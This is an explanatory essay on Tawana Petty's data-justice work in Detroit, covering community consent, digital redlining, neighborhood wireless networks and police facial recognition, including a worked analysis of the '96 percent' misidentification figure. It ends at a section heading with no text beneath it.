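# Tawana Petty on consent, digital redlining and community control of data

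## Petty's start in Detroit and the interviews on data as a means of control, to 2018

Tawana Petty is an organizer, poet and author in Detroit. Her work concerns the data that governments and companies gather about Black and low-income people, and whether those people have any say in it. Her own biography lists several posts in this field. She co-led Our Data Bodies, a research and organizing project in Charlotte, Detroit and Los Angeles. She ran the data justice program at the Detroit Community Technology Project, led national organizing for Data for Black Lives, and headed policy and advocacy work at the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. From 2016 through 2024 she also convened the Detroit Digital Justice Coalition, a network that runs neighborhood technology fairs. She performs poetry as Honeycomb and founded Petty Propolis, an artist incubator.

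In Petty and Bussey's interview *Creating a Culture of Consent for Our Digital Future* (2024), Petty calls herself "more of a culture shifter", not someone who trains people in online security. Much of her work is collective. She wrote the two main texts of the years to 2018 with others, the first with four co-authors and the second with three.

Detroit had about 672,000 residents, according to Detroit Future City (2017), a local planning organization. In her 2020 column *Why Detroit must ban facial recognition*, Petty put the number of Black residents at more than 500,000 and described high concentrations of poverty, unemployment and unaffordable water. Bridge Michigan reported that between 2002 and 2016 the county foreclosed on 143,958 Detroit houses and listed them for tax auction, a number equal to 37% of the city's properties. The city added unpaid water bills to property tax, so a family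 that fell behind on water could lose its house, according to Michigan Public's *Citizen research links Detroit water shutoffs, tax foreclosures* (2016). A poor household in Detroit therefore dealt constantly with offices that kept files and could shut off its water or take its home.

Data extraction means taking information from people who have little say over how it is collected or later used. For example, a housing applicant may have to list every past address and never learn which other agencies receive the list. AI ethics is the set of principles and tests, such as fairness, transparency and accountability, for building and using AI acceptably. Data justice is a wider standard. Its supporters judge a data system by who holds power over it and whom it harms, as well as by its accuracy.

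If software scores applicants for public housing, an ethics reviewer would check whether the scores are equally accurate for Black and white applicants, and whether anyone can explain them. Someone working from data justice would also ask who decided to score applicants and whether the applicants could have stopped it. *From access and transparency to refusal* (2023), a paper on algorithms in public services, distinguishes the two approaches more sharply. It argues that remedies built on access, inclusion and transparency pay too little attention to the social relations around a technology, and so risk misidentifying where the harm lies. That is a little hard on AI ethics, since accountability also concerns power.

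Petty came to these issues through political history. She studied radical Black movements under Grace Lee Boggs, the Detroit philosopher and activist, according to the Computer Says Maybe podcast episode *To be Seen and not Watched w/ Tawana Petty*. She told Wildgen in *Racial Disparities in Facial Recognition Technology Use in Policing* that around 2011 or 2012 she began to read more about COINTELPRO and what it had done to organizers, which started her thinking about "digital consent and surveillance". COINTELPRO was the program under which the FBI spied on, infiltrated and disrupted political groups from 1956 to 1971, including civil rights and Black Power organizations. The people in those files had never agreed to the collection and could not see, correct or take back what the bureau held.

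An organizer who knows that history has reason to ask the same questions about a benefits office or an app. But unlike the FBI agents, who set out to damage their targets, a caseworker who asks for a pay stub usually means no harm. If data collection by ordinary agencies is a means of control, it must cause harm in some other way, and the Our Data Bodies interviews are Petty's main evidence for how.

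### The Our Data Bodies interviews

Petty says her steady work on data began in 2015 with Our Data Bodies. Five people ran the project: Petty in Detroit, Tamika Lewis in Charlotte, Mariella Saba in Los Angeles, and the academics Seeta Peña Gangadharan of the London School of Economics (LSE) and Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist at the University at Albany. The LSE describes the project as a three-year participatory study of digital privacy and "data rights" among low-income adults, in which grassroots organizations worked with the academics. The plan also included a nationally representative survey.

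The Digital Trust Foundation, the Institute of International Education, the Media Democracy Fund and the Mozilla Foundation funded the study of data collection. The Digital Trust Foundation was created as a result of a class action lawsuit against Facebook.

The team published an early account, *From Paranoia to Power*, in 2016 and its interim report for Detroit, *Reclaiming our data* (Petty, Saba and colleagues, 2018), two years later. By then it had completed nearly 135 in-depth interviews across the three cities. The team collected stories from residents of the most historically marginalized neighborhoods rather than seeking a cross-section of each city. InterAccess, a Toronto arts center, lists this method as "storytelling as research".

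Gangadharan described these people in *Technologies of control and our right of refusal*, a talk from about 2019. Those in Charlotte were looking for decent work and felt marked by a criminal record or a credit score. The Detroiters had lived through the 2008 financial crisis and water and power shutoffs, and felt lenders and even the state preyed on them for being in debt. In Los Angeles most were unhoused, in encampments or in public housing, and many thought welfare agencies monitored everything they did.

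Petty and colleagues write that people across the interviews had to "trade away their data to attain basic human needs". They connect surveillance and data collection with lost benefits and job opportunities, insecure housing and policing, and they found a recurring pattern of families separated by prison, deportation or foster care. Some interviewees were resigned and others resisted. Many also wanted institutions to see and hear them as whole human beings, which an argument for privacy alone leaves out.

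Petty and colleagues write that data stays with their interviewees "far longer than more advantaged groups", whether it records an error or something the person has since overcome. This may well be true, but interviews in marginalized neighborhoods cannot show a difference from people who live elsewhere.

### How a record comes to count against someone

In these accounts, a person who needs housing, work or benefits must hand over information to apply, and goes without if they refuse. The office keeps the record or passes it on. Later, someone who may know nothing of the circumstances reads the record and decides against the applicant, without anyone involved necessarily wishing them harm.

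Mika told the team that public housing tenants in Los Angeles go through a review every year. Gangadharan quotes Mika as saying that, to stay, tenants must "reassure them that you are poor and doing bad." A housing authority that sets rents by income needs to know what tenants earn. Mika objected to the incentive this creates, because a tenant who has to keep proving hardship has little reason to escape it.

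People tend to lose track of their information when offices begin to share it. Petty told Built In's *Racial Equity in Data Integration* that integration, the linking of records from separate agencies, can begin with biased data, which then passes "through so many systems" and keeps someone from getting a job or a house. Lewis gave the same outlet an example from North Carolina, where homeless shelters and food pantries joined their systems and people who used several services were targeted for suspected abuse of those services. A poor family might be expected to use both a shelter and a pantry, but a suspicious administrator looking at the combined records can read this as cheating.

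Of the residents Gangadharan quotes, Bebop, a Detroiter, comes closest to having lived through the whole sequence. Bebop had gone through a foreclosure, a bankruptcy and a utility shutoff. Anyone who needs a home, credit and running services has to deal with institutions, and Bebop's dealings with a lender, a court and a utility each left a record. Bebop said it was all now "out there for everybody to see" and connected this with being able to provide for children and grandchildren. These hardships could harm Bebop again whenever a landlord, lender or employer looked them up.

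Bebop does not describe a particular refusal, but Jill, in Charlotte, does. Jill pleaded guilty to a charge of passing worthless checks in 2003. Almost fifteen years later, Jill still could not find permanent employment and said that "all of my jobs have been temporary positions or contract positions". Jill's record began in a courtroom rather than on an application form, but it led to the same result.

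People often struggle to find out which record harmed them. Writing for an LSE blog, Gangadharan gives the example of the Coordinated Entry System in Los Angeles, which governs who gets housing. When the reasons for a denial are unclear, an applicant can't tell what to correct and has no one to argue with.

Public services cannot run without personal information, and some employers have fair reasons to ask about a conviction. Neither point defeats the argument, because the dispute is mostly about what happens to the information after people provide it. An office can ask for a pay stub without keeping it for ten years or sending it to the next agency. The Detroit Digital Justice Coalition asked the city to make this kind of change by not retaining the personal data that residents supply when they apply for services.

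### The *Digital Defense Playbook*

Many interviewees were already resisting. Gangadharan reports that some went to great lengths to correct inaccurate records about themselves, while others fed false signals into data systems or left social media. Sam, a Detroiter, said, "I don't think I've surrendered". However, these tactics are more practical in some situations than in others. Anyone can close a social media account, but a tenant who skips the annual review may lose the apartment. When a basic need is at stake, refusing alone is risky and changes little, which is a good reason to organize.

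Gangadharan, Petty and colleagues (2018) turned the interviews into a workbook, *Digital defense playbook*, for that purpose. Allied Media Projects, a Detroit media organization, describes how the workbook was developed. Lewis went to a conference in 2017 and compiled quick tips on data and algorithms from what people in Charlotte had told the project. Saba, who was working with the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition and residents of Skid Row in Los Angeles, had begun to develop a framework for community defense named "Power Not Paranoia". Later that year, Petty, Gangadharan and Lewis tried out drafts at another event and found that engineers and academics liked them too.

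The book is for people who run workshops. It has instructions for group activities, tip sheets, reflection pieces and residents' stories, and it explains data sharing through analogies and everyday scenarios. One diagram is titled "Mapping your data self". Participants consider how to talk about and confront data collection in a way that eases the strain of being profiled, and how to turn those conversations into collective strength.

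The slogan addresses a problem in teaching this material. A workshop that only lists how police, hospitals and welfare offices track people could leave participants more frightened, and frightened people may stay away from services they need. Petty has also met with resignation. She told Bussey that many people have been pushed into "a mindset of powerlessness", in which they assume that institutions have all their information anyway. In her experience as an organizer, the more she encourages people to believe they have a voice, the more they push back. Nobody appears to have tested the *Playbook* against another way of teaching.

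Gangadharan and colleagues also hoped to clarify "the differences between being safe and being secure". Security here means guarding and watching, with locks, cameras, patrols and background checks. Safety means having what people need to live without fear, including housing, food, water and neighbors who will help. A camera at an apartment building's door may make the building more secure, but it doesn't help a tenant whose water has been shut off.

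Petty carried the idea into her 2020 fellowship project at Stanford, which, according to Stanford CCSRE's *Tawana Petty*, treats the confusion of safety with security as centuries old. The Detroit Community Technology Project's *Data Justice* page, which describes the program she directed, holds that true safety depends on stronger personal ties, resources and opportunities. It also concludes that organizations with a security or surveillance mindset tend to make marginalized people less safe. Interviews can support this in one sense, because people who feel watched do not feel safe. Establishing whether security and surveillance measures also fail to prevent crime would require crime data, and a neighborhood could reasonably want both streetlights and police. The distinction is most useful as an argument about what a city should pay for first.

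### How far the interviews reach

In-depth interviews are useful for learning how harms happen, and a single credible account is enough to show that a harm can happen in a certain way. No database of job applications would have revealed that a tenant experiences an annual review as a demand to stay poor. The team conducted nearly 135 interviews and heard the same complaints in three very different cities, so the problems are unlikely to have come from one badly run office.

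The interviews don't show how common these experiences are. The team chose neighborhoods where it expected trouble, so the share of interviewees with a given experience would be a poor estimate for Detroit as a whole. In a survey by the Detroit Digital Justice Coalition, half of the respondents said that an agency had asked them for data they were uncomfortable sharing, but many respondents already knew the organizers, so the survey has a similar weakness.

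Interviews also cannot establish causes. Jill blames the 2003 conviction for years of temporary work and is probably right, at least in part, but the local job market, racial discrimination and gaps in a work history could all produce the same result. To separate the conviction's effect from these, a researcher would have to send employers matched applications that differ only in the criminal record.

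Critics of data sharing face a difficulty here, because the best way to count these harms is often to link records. The Charlotte Urban Institute's *Three takeaways from new report on homelessness and incarceration in Charlotte-Mecklenburg* covers 18,878 adults who spent time in the county's jails between 2016 and 2018. Nearly 7% of them experienced homelessness in the two years before or after. This figure can help advocates argue for housing on release, and interviews could not have supplied it. But it depends on linking information about jail and homelessness, which would be ruinous for the people concerned if a landlord had it.

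The Charlotte Urban Institute's *Highlights from the 2024 State of Our Data Report* (2024) defends linked records as a way to coordinate services and notice gaps, but the institute's researchers seem aware of the problem, conceding that "most of our data are collected on difficult days in people's lives". This is close to what Bebop said, though it comes from people who work with the data. Even if every entry is accurate, a file drawn mostly from someone's difficult days gives a poor picture of the person.

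Petty has not argued for an end to all record linking. She and Lewis contributed to an earlier version of a toolkit on racial equity in data integration, as Responsible Data's *Technological Refusal When Our Bodies Are at Stake* notes. The current version, AISP's *A Toolkit for Centering Racial Equity Throughout Data Integration* (2025), compares public data systems with the railroads and highways that brought prosperity to some communities and destroyed others. It supports building such systems if they serve racial equity and the public. The toolkit offers guidance and does not measure harm, but it accepts the possibility that the interviewees described and treats the outcome as dependent on who takes part in the design. Built In reports one way to put that condition into practice, which is to hold several rounds of review before agencies link their records and to draw some of the reviewers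 from local collaboratives or nonprofits.

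## Consent and community ownership of technology, 2017 to 2024

Petty's work on consent concerns people whose records are linked in a database without their agreement, a problem that remains even if outside reviewers improve the database. Her work builds on a project started by Una Lee, a designer, and Dann Toliver. While making the Ripple Mapping Tool, an app that collects stories from participants in community programs, Lee and Toliver saw that some participants might not want their names to appear. According to the Design Justice Network's *DJN Spotlight January*, this led them to ask whether technology could have a higher standard of consent than a checked box.

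Lee and Toliver's self-published booklet *Building Consentful Tech* (2017) proposed a standard for consent to the use of personal data. It describes a person's data as a "digital body" whose parts sit on many companies' servers. Someone who lets an app use their location for one trip has not agreed to tracking afterward, just as a patient who agrees to one operation has not agreed to a second. Consentful technology lets people freely agree to, refuse and withdraw each use of their data. Lee and Toliver avoided the word "consensual" because it suggested a single request, and they think of consent as something people can keep giving or stop giving.

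### The FRIES tests

The zine adapts FRIES, five tests that the reproductive health organization Planned Parenthood uses to explain sexual consent. Consent is *freely given* when nobody gets it through pressure or trickery, so an app with a misleading interface fails. It is *reversible* when people can later limit access to their data or remove it. It is *informed* when they have a plain-language account of what the system stores and what could go wrong. It is *enthusiastic* when they want the arrangement. In Lee and Toliver's view, someone who hands over data only because a necessary service requires it has not consented. *Specific* consent covers one use, and a company may not add data that it scraped or bought elsewhere.

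Most of this has a counterpart in European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023) quotes it, requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" and lets people withdraw it at any time. Enthusiasm has no counterpart, because the regulation requires only a clear signal of agreement, whereas Lee and Toliver also care whether the person wanted to agree.

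Weak consent harms some people much more than others. When Facebook introduced photo tagging, anyone could tag anyone. For many users the worst result was an unflattering picture, but a tag on an old photograph could out a trans person and put their job or housing at risk. After many complaints, Facebook eventually let users approve tags, but Lee and Toliver object that it still kept tagged photos and used them to improve its face recognition.

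### What Petty added

Petty joined Lee as co-author of the curriculum that followed, *From Protecting Ourselves to Taking Care of Each Other* (2021). Data for Black Lives released it jointly with Lee's project and, on its *Consentful Tech Curriculum* page, recommends it for classrooms, community groups, technology teams and design studios. In Petty, Williams and Fazeli's *Mycelium Is Technology Is Power Is Poetry*, a published conversation, Petty counts the curriculum among the work she is proudest of and says it matters because of the shift described in its title.

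Choosing a better password or turning off location tracking does nothing for people whose details someone else gives away. The zine already had an example of this, in which anyone can type another person's name and email address into an open Google spreadsheet, even if that person has never used the service. Lee and Toliver recommend asking first. If the aim is to care for others, the duty falls on whoever holds the information, including a friend with a phone full of photographs or an organizer with a sign-in sheet. That seems fairer than advice on self-defense alone, since the people with the least time and money for security often have the most to lose. However, neighbors who take care of one another's data have no power over a landlord or a state agency.

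Petty's 2024 interview with Bussey is about changing what people expect from such institutions. She uses "culture of consent" to mean that people should be able to understand what they are agreeing to, opt out of systems and decline to give their data away. The obstacle she meets most often is the resignation described earlier. When people tell her they have nothing to hide, she asks them to imagine a government or technology company watching everything they do in their apartment. She also wants agencies to adopt the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding White House document from 2022. Under it, people could opt out of an automated system and reach a human instead "where appropriate", a phrase that gives agencies a lot of discretion not to offer the choice.

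Petty expects consent to be "one of the hardest things to systematize". She does not rank the five tests, but she singles out revocability and reversibility, where she sees a lot of resistance from companies that already hold people's data. She says agencies don't want to give the data back because "it's worth lots of money". Withdrawal is also harder to carry out in practice. A company can meet the other tests largely by changing how it asks for consent, but to honor a withdrawal it has to find every copy of the data, including those it sold or merged with other files.

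### A face scan for food assistance

Suppose a woman applies for food assistance and the agency will deny her benefits unless she submits a face scan, which software will compare with her driver's license photo.

Her consent is not freely given. *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning* (2024) turns the European guidelines on freely given consent into a formula, ¬P ∧ ¬C ∧ G ∧ ¬D. Consent is free only if there is no power imbalance (P), no bundling with other terms (C), a separate choice for each use (G) and no detriment from refusing (D). All four conditions must hold, and the agency fails at least those on power and detriment. The guidelines still allow a powerful organization to rely on consent if it can show that people lose nothing by refusing or withdrawing.

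Her consent is reversible if the agency will delete the scan on request after approval, but that right is worth little if deletion also ends her benefit. The informed test is the easiest to pass, because a short notice could tell her who runs the software, how long they keep the scan and what happens if the software wrongly reports no match. She is presumably not enthusiastic, since she puts up with the scan only to get groceries. Her consent is specific if the agency uses the image only to check her identity, but not once a fraud unit or the police can search it.

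Two tests therefore fail because refusing the scan would be to her detriment. Another way to apply would fix this, but better wording on the form would not. If she could show her license at a nearby office and get an answer just as quickly, refusing would do her little harm, and some applicants would happily choose the scan to save a trip. If the office were two hours away, refusing would again be to her detriment.

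The agency may have a good reason to check identities, since thieves do claim benefits in other people's names. It could argue that the scan is necessary and proportionate, and European law allows public bodies to process data on grounds other than consent. But it should make that argument openly instead of pointing to a box the applicant had to check. *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (2023) examines a similar problem in employment, using FRIES to define meaningful consent where the employer holds most of the power.

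### Objections to consent

Enthusiasm is an odd requirement for a compulsory public service. Reluctance is a reason to stop having sex, but hardly anyone thinks the government should stop collecting tax information just because few people file their returns with enthusiasm. Lee and Toliver also offer a more modest test, which is whether there is "an option not to use this technology". This test suits public services better because an official can check whether an alternative exists without judging anyone's feelings.

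People also cannot read every policy. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which very few users pay close attention to consent notices, which are long, full of legal terms and sometimes designed to mislead. Constant requests wear people down until they click without thinking. Software can make some of the choices for them. Global Privacy Control, a browser setting, sends the user's preference to every site, but Kyi and colleagues point out that Chrome and Safari do not offer it and that it cannot distinguish a site the user trusts from one they don't. Petty concedes that policies "aren't always super accessible", and she and her colleagues try to explain them to residents. That helps the people who come to an event, but nobody could do it for every app.

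The most serious objection is that one person's data reveals facts about others. Viljoen (2021) argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* that companies collect data mainly to learn how groups of people behave, then apply what they learn to everyone who shares the relevant traits. For example, if thousands of drivers let an insurer track their phones, the insurer might find that people who drive home after midnight make more claims. It could then charge more to a night-shift nurse who refused tracking, as long as it learned her working hours some other way. Every tracked driver's consent could have passed all five FRIES tests. The LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* makes the same point about "gold standard consent" given to Google.

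Viljoen concludes that individual rights cannot represent the interests of everyone affected and that data needs democratic institutions. This conclusion is a problem for FRIES as a complete standard, but not as a minimum. It also complicates the right to opt out, because Viljoen wants to allow socially beneficial uses of data. If enough people withdrew from a study of lead in drinking water, for example, their neighbors might never learn of the danger.

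The last difficulty is that an AI model already trained on a photograph keeps what it learned even after the photograph is deleted. Machine unlearning is the attempt to reverse this. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines unlearning as exact if it yields the same distribution of possible models as training from scratch without the data to be forgotten. *Position* calls this "rarely attainable for large-scale models", so most researchers accept an approximation, in which the two distributions differ by no more than a set tolerance.

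Many methods that researchers call unlearning only train a language model to refuse a question or make a certain answer less likely. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which rephrasing the question, asking it in another language or training the model slightly further brought the supposedly forgotten material back. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, also distinguish removing knowledge from suppressing it, and they list scale and repeated requests as practical obstacles. A company would face repeated requests if people withdrew consent one at a time.

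Both papers concern language models, but the comparison with retraining makes sense for face recognition too. If the benefits agency's contractor had trained its software on applicants' scans, deleting one woman's file would not undo the training. Her face probably changed the software very little, so she may not lose much. It would be different if every applicant in the state withdrew. Retraining the software without their scans would work, but the contractor would have to pay for it and so would have one more reason to resist. The best time to ask for consent to training is therefore before training begins.

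### Community ownership

A group can do some things that an individual cannot. If one neighbor's data affects the others, the neighbors can decide together whether to share it, and if nobody has time to read a contract, they can ask a few trained people to read it for everyone. Detroit organizers were working on shared control before the curriculum appeared, and Petty's colleagues did much of this work.

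The Detroit Digital Justice Coalition, which Petty helped convene, treats communication as a human right and works from four principles: access, participation, common ownership and healthy communities. Petty told Bussey that she lives by these principles and that those of the environmental justice movement inspired them. Lee and Toliver connect each one with consent. For them, access should be equitable, people should take part in designing what they use, they should own and control their digital bodies, and communities should rest on interactions that people agree to. Ownership here differs from the coalition's common ownership, since neighbors can own an antenna together but few would want to own one another's medical records.

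After Detroit launched an open data website in 2015, the Detroit Digital Justice Coalition and the Detroit Community Technology Project applied these ideas to city records. They asked residents how the published data could help or hurt them, and the groups' *Guidelines for Equitable Open Data in Detroit* describes some specific fears. A scrapper could use the city's list of open complaints to find an abandoned car. Published blight tickets could damage a neighborhood's reputation and affect property values or redlining, the denial of loans by district. The city disguised crime locations by shifting them at random within a block, but on a nearly empty block the shifted location may still point to the victim's house.

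The guidelines ask the city not to retain applicants' personal data. They also call for outside security audits, clear definitions of terms such as "blight", in-person sessions for residents, advance notice of new releases and more data about powerful institutions. Residents especially wanted records of utility shutoffs and development projects, which were often held by contractors and quasi-public bodies not covered by public records law. The public could nominate new datasets, but the city had approved only one of more than 30 suggestions. The guidelines were requests that the city could ignore. They do not name Petty, and McInchak, of the Detroit Community Technology Project, wrote the published summary.

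Residents have more control over the Equitable Internet Initiative, a set of neighborhood wireless networks. YES! Magazine's *When They Couldn't Afford Internet Service, They Built Their Own* dates the launch to 2016, when Diana Nucera was executive director of the Detroit Community Technology Project. The project's *Digital Stewards Program* describes a plan to share three gigabit connections among 150 households at 25 megabits per second. The accounts of the networks do not credit Petty with building them.

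Each network has a local partner: Grace in Action in Southwest Detroit, the Church of the Messiah in Islandview, and the North End Woodward Community Coalition in the North End. Residents known as Digital Stewards build and maintain the equipment. The Detroit Community Technology Project's *Equitable Internet Initiative* page reports that 45 of them completed a 20-week training in organizing and wireless engineering in 2017. The Consentful Tech Project also brought Lee's ideas to the stewards, training them to encourage good consent in their work.

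The organizers describe the networks as "neighborhood-governed" and, in the Equitable Internet Initiative's *Gigabit Detroit Amplify the Wifi* fundraiser, as "community-owned", though neither phrase makes clear who legally owns an antenna on someone's roof. The fundraiser asked for money to pay for equipment, the stewards' work and the main internet connection, so the neighborhoods run the last stretch of the network but still have to buy the connection that feeds it.

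By 2018 the networks had connected more than 150 homes, a tiny share of a city with a severe shortage of home broadband. The North End partner expanded into Highland Park in 2019, and the Benton Institute's *Equitable Internet Initiative to Accelerate Outreach, Training, and Wireless Broadband Internet Sharing* describes a later fiber pilot. At least part of the system has lasted. In a conversation with Petty and colleagues around 2025, Fazeli said the network had made her work on their publication possible. The Southwest network has since gained, or is gaining, equipment on top of Detroit's old train station. Michigan Central, which runs the redeveloped station, advertises service at $10 a month without a contract. The project's own dated milestones stop at 2019, so the number of homes connected in 2026 is uncertain.

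A neighborhood that runs its own network can decide which user records to keep and refuse to sell them. This addresses the problem of unreadable policies, but only for internet access. The woman applying for food assistance could use a community connection, but the agency would still demand a face scan.

### Who speaks for a community

To change that demand, residents would need authority over data that other people hold. Community data sovereignty is a community's authority to decide how anyone collects, holds and uses data about it. The phrase describes where Petty's argument leads, though she does not use it in her conversations with Bussey or with Williams and Fazeli. Terra Firma's entry on *Building Consentful Tech*, in a Toronto arts center's database, applies the term "data sovereignty" to Lee and Toliver's zine.

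The idea of community control of data owes most to Indigenous peoples, whom governments and researchers had long studied without giving them control of the results. In the late 1990s First Nations in Canada set out the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession for information about their communities. In 2019 an international Indigenous network published the CARE principles of collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. These claims rest on Indigenous peoples' right to govern themselves. Many Indigenous nations have their own governments and membership rules, whereas a Detroit neighborhood has neither and its residents may disagree about its boundaries.

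Who can consent for a community matters as soon as its members disagree. Suppose a hospital wants to use a neighborhood's asthma records to find sources of pollution. Some parents badly want the study, while others fear that insurers or landlords will see the results. A church or block club could answer for the neighborhood, but the people who attend its meetings may differ from those who don't.

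Kyi and colleagues propose a "consent assembly", chosen by lottery, that could refuse a proposed use of data or set conditions on it. It would work like existing citizens' assemblies, for which organizers typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random and select between 30 and 200 volunteers who resemble the population. The members hear from experts and interested parties, deliberate and make recommendations. Kyi and colleagues would also balance the panel by attitudes to privacy and let marginalized groups decide separately where their risks differ. They have not yet tested the design with a real assembly. Even separate groups would have dissenters, and someone would still have to decide who belongs to which group.

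One reasonable rule would require the community's approval and also let each person refuse, so a majority could stop the asthma study but could not force a family into it. This protects people who want to keep their data out but is harder on those who want to share when the majority says no. With genetic data, the conflict has no simple solution, because a person who publishes their own genome also reveals part of a sibling's.

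## Digital redlining and facial recognition in Detroit, 2016 to 2026

In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, graded Detroit neighborhoods by mortgage risk and colored the lowest grade red on its maps. Its appraisers counted Black residents as a reason for a low grade. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) refused to insure most mortgages in Black areas. In 1941 a Detroit developer built a half-mile concrete wall near Eight Mile Road, between a Black neighborhood and new houses for white buyers, so that the FHA would insure mortgages on the new houses. Congress outlawed redlining in 1968, but by then a generation of Black families had missed the chance to build wealth by owning a home.

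Digital redlining means using digital technology to create or deepen inequality between groups or neighborhoods. Chris Gilliard, a privacy scholar who taught at a community college outside Detroit, popularized the term. In one of his examples, a student searched for research on revenge porn on a strictly filtered campus network, found very little, and could reasonably have concluded that little existed.

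In the simplest form of digital redlining, an internet company withholds good service from a neighborhood. In 2017 two advocacy groups, the National Digital Inclusion Alliance and Connect Your Community, found that AT&T had left most of Cleveland's high-poverty neighborhoods out of an upgrade to faster service. AT&T denied discriminating.

Detroit had poor internet access when Project Green Light began. *The New York Times* reported in 2016, using Federal Communications Commission figures, that four in ten residents had no broadband. That was more than a quarter of a million people, far too many for the small neighborhood wireless networks to serve. The figure does not by itself show redlining, since some households may have good service available but be unable to afford it. Distinguishing the two requires comparing what companies offer in each neighborhood, as the Cleveland groups did.

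Digital redlining can also mean using data to watch or exclude a district's residents. ProPublica showed in 2016 that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude users by "ethnic affinity", which the company had inferred from their activity.

Petty connects the two forms. She told Bussey that people whom society deems undesirable end up "contained within these overly surveilled communities", while wealthier and whiter people move about freely. She added that even when people have no internet access, "these systems still have access to us". A Detroiter without a home connection may struggle to apply for a job online, but a camera at the gas station still records them. Petty does not use the phrase "digital redlining" in that interview, her interview with Wildgen or her 2020 column, so the phrase describes her argument but is not her own label.

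Petty and Gilliard also discussed Detroit in a joint University of Michigan talk, *Interrogating the Quiet Escalation of Tech Billionaire Influence on Detroit’s Future*. They covered Palantir's advertising in the city, a defense contractor's move to the riverfront and a "drone highway" planned at the redeveloped train station, and asked what these developments mean for a mostly Black city where more than half of young people live in poverty. The same station figures in the Southwest neighborhood's wireless network, so the site may both help residents get online and bring drones overhead. At the talk, Petty read "Dear Detroit", a poem that calls the city "the mirror image of endurance".

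### From a camera to an arrest

Project Green Light started in 2016. Petty told Wildgen she first heard that it would cover eight or nine late-night gas stations. She said she only made a note to keep an eye on it, which she now considers naive. A business that joins must buy at least four high-definition cameras, brighter lights, signs and a green light that drivers can see. The cameras send live video to the police department's Real Time Crime Center, according to CrimeSolutions, a federal database that rates crime programs.

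The program had 88 businesses by the end of 2016, and researchers later studied 560 addresses that joined over the next three years. If all of them stayed and had the minimum number of cameras, the police had nearly 2,600 cameras by 2020. The "more than 500" cameras reported in Biometric Update's *Detroit officials deny police use real-time facial recognition with city surveillance network* are therefore probably locations. The program is still active, but the number of cameras in late 2026 is uncertain. The police have also added license plate readers. Ziyad (2025), in *Board of Police Commissioners*, recorded 566 in use and another 55 on vehicles.

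Business owners agree to the cameras, but their customers don't, and the outdoor cameras also capture nearby streets. Of the 560 addresses, 87 were residential, a category that includes rental and subsidized housing. A tenant who objects may have to move to avoid the cameras. The residential sites are the clearest case for calling the program redlining. Gas stations fit the label less well because police chose early sites partly by their crime records and the owners volunteered.

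Police also give 911 calls from Green Light businesses priority over similar calls from other addresses, although the most serious crimes still come first. The equipment costs a business at least $4,000, according to Deadline Detroit, so a shop that can't afford it may wait longer for an officer. This unequal service resembles the old redlining more closely than the cameras do.

The face searches use a separate system. In 2017 the police signed a three-year, $1 million contract with DataWorks Plus, as Biometric Update's *Detroit police adding facial recognition to video crime monitoring program* reported. An investigator starts with a "probe" photo, such as a still from a security video or a picture from social media. The software compares the face with stored mugshots and driver's license photos and ranks the people who look most similar. An analyst picks a possible match, a second analyst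 checks it, and a supervisor approves it. A detective then receives the name as a lead and may show a witness the person's photo in a lineup, ask a prosecutor to approve a warrant, and make an arrest.

The software searches driver's license photos, so its searches can include almost any Michigan driver. Those drivers supplied a photo in order to drive, so their consent does not meet the "specific" requirement in FRIES.

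### The *Wired* column and its demands

*Wired* first published Petty's column *Defending Black Lives Means Banning Facial Recognition* in July 2020, soon after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Petty argues that ending police violence requires ending police surveillance. She writes that the public sees videos of people police have hurt but seldom sees the surveillance that came first. She traces this surveillance to the branding of enslaved people and to the lantern laws of the 18th century, which required enslaved people in New York to carry a light after dark.

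The column's best-known phrase is that Black communities "want to be seen, not watched". Being seen here means that the city notices when a street is dark or a family has no water, and acts. Petty complains that Detroit instead spent millions on surveillance. She also reports that police used Green Light to ticket people for breaking pandemic orders, with fines of up to $1,000. The number of tickets is unclear because the city council had twice asked for details and received no answer.

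Petty wanted Detroit to let its face-search contract lapse, abolish Project Green Light and ban facial recognition, as Oakland and Boston had done. She also called for a federal ban and for a local ordinance requiring public approval before police bought or used surveillance technology.

The council passed that ordinance, Community Input Over Government Surveillance, in 2021. City departments must now publish a report on a proposed surveillance technology, and the council must hold a hearing and vote. This gives residents a chance to object, but the council can still approve the technology. The city also renewed the contract, and the police had spent $2,373,084 on the software by the time payments stopped in 2022, according to BridgeDetroit.

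Some of the column's factual claims are too strong. Petty writes that cameras catch Detroiters' faces everywhere and that algorithms analyze them. DataWorks had sold the police software that could scan live video, but city officials denied using it that way, and the 2019 policy prohibited it. Police ran 115 searches in 2020, on still images. As far as the records show, most of these images did not come from Green Light. Vice (2020) reported that of the 70 searches through June 22 that year, 31 used photos from social media and 18 used images from security cameras.

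Petty's claim about who bore the risk is better supported. In 68 of those 70 searches, the probe photo showed a Black person. This doesn't prove that police chose whom to search for by race, because Detroit is mostly Black and the right comparison would be with the racial makeup of suspects in serious crimes. But almost every mistake would affect a Black person.

### What the 96 percent means

Petty writes in the column that the software is wrong "up to 96 percent of the time", a figure she attributes to the police chief. According to Vice, James Craig, then chief, told a public meeting in June 2020 that if police used the technology by itself, "96 percent of the time it would misidentify". Craig was estimating how often police would name the wrong person if they accepted the software's answer without further investigation, and he added that relying on it alone would be against policy. The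 estimate did not come from a test of the software, and DataWorks told Vice that it kept no statistics on accuracy in real use.

A high failure rate per search is compatible with very accurate software. Consider a hypothetical database of one million photos, and suppose the software falsely matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. One search then produces about

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

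false candidates, beside at most one true match. A detective who picked one of the eleven at random would be wrong about 91% of the time, even though the software had judged 99.999% of the photos correctly. If the culprit was not in the database, every candidate would be innocent. And if the software made false matches twice as often among Black faces, a search of a million Black people's photos would produce about 20 false candidates instead of 10.

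Real searches can return longer lists. Todd Pastorini of DataWorks told Vice that the software returns hundreds of candidates. Nearly all of them must be wrong, because each search is for one person. Craig's figure is therefore good evidence that a match means little until police corroborate it, but not that the software is bad.

### Evidence on crime

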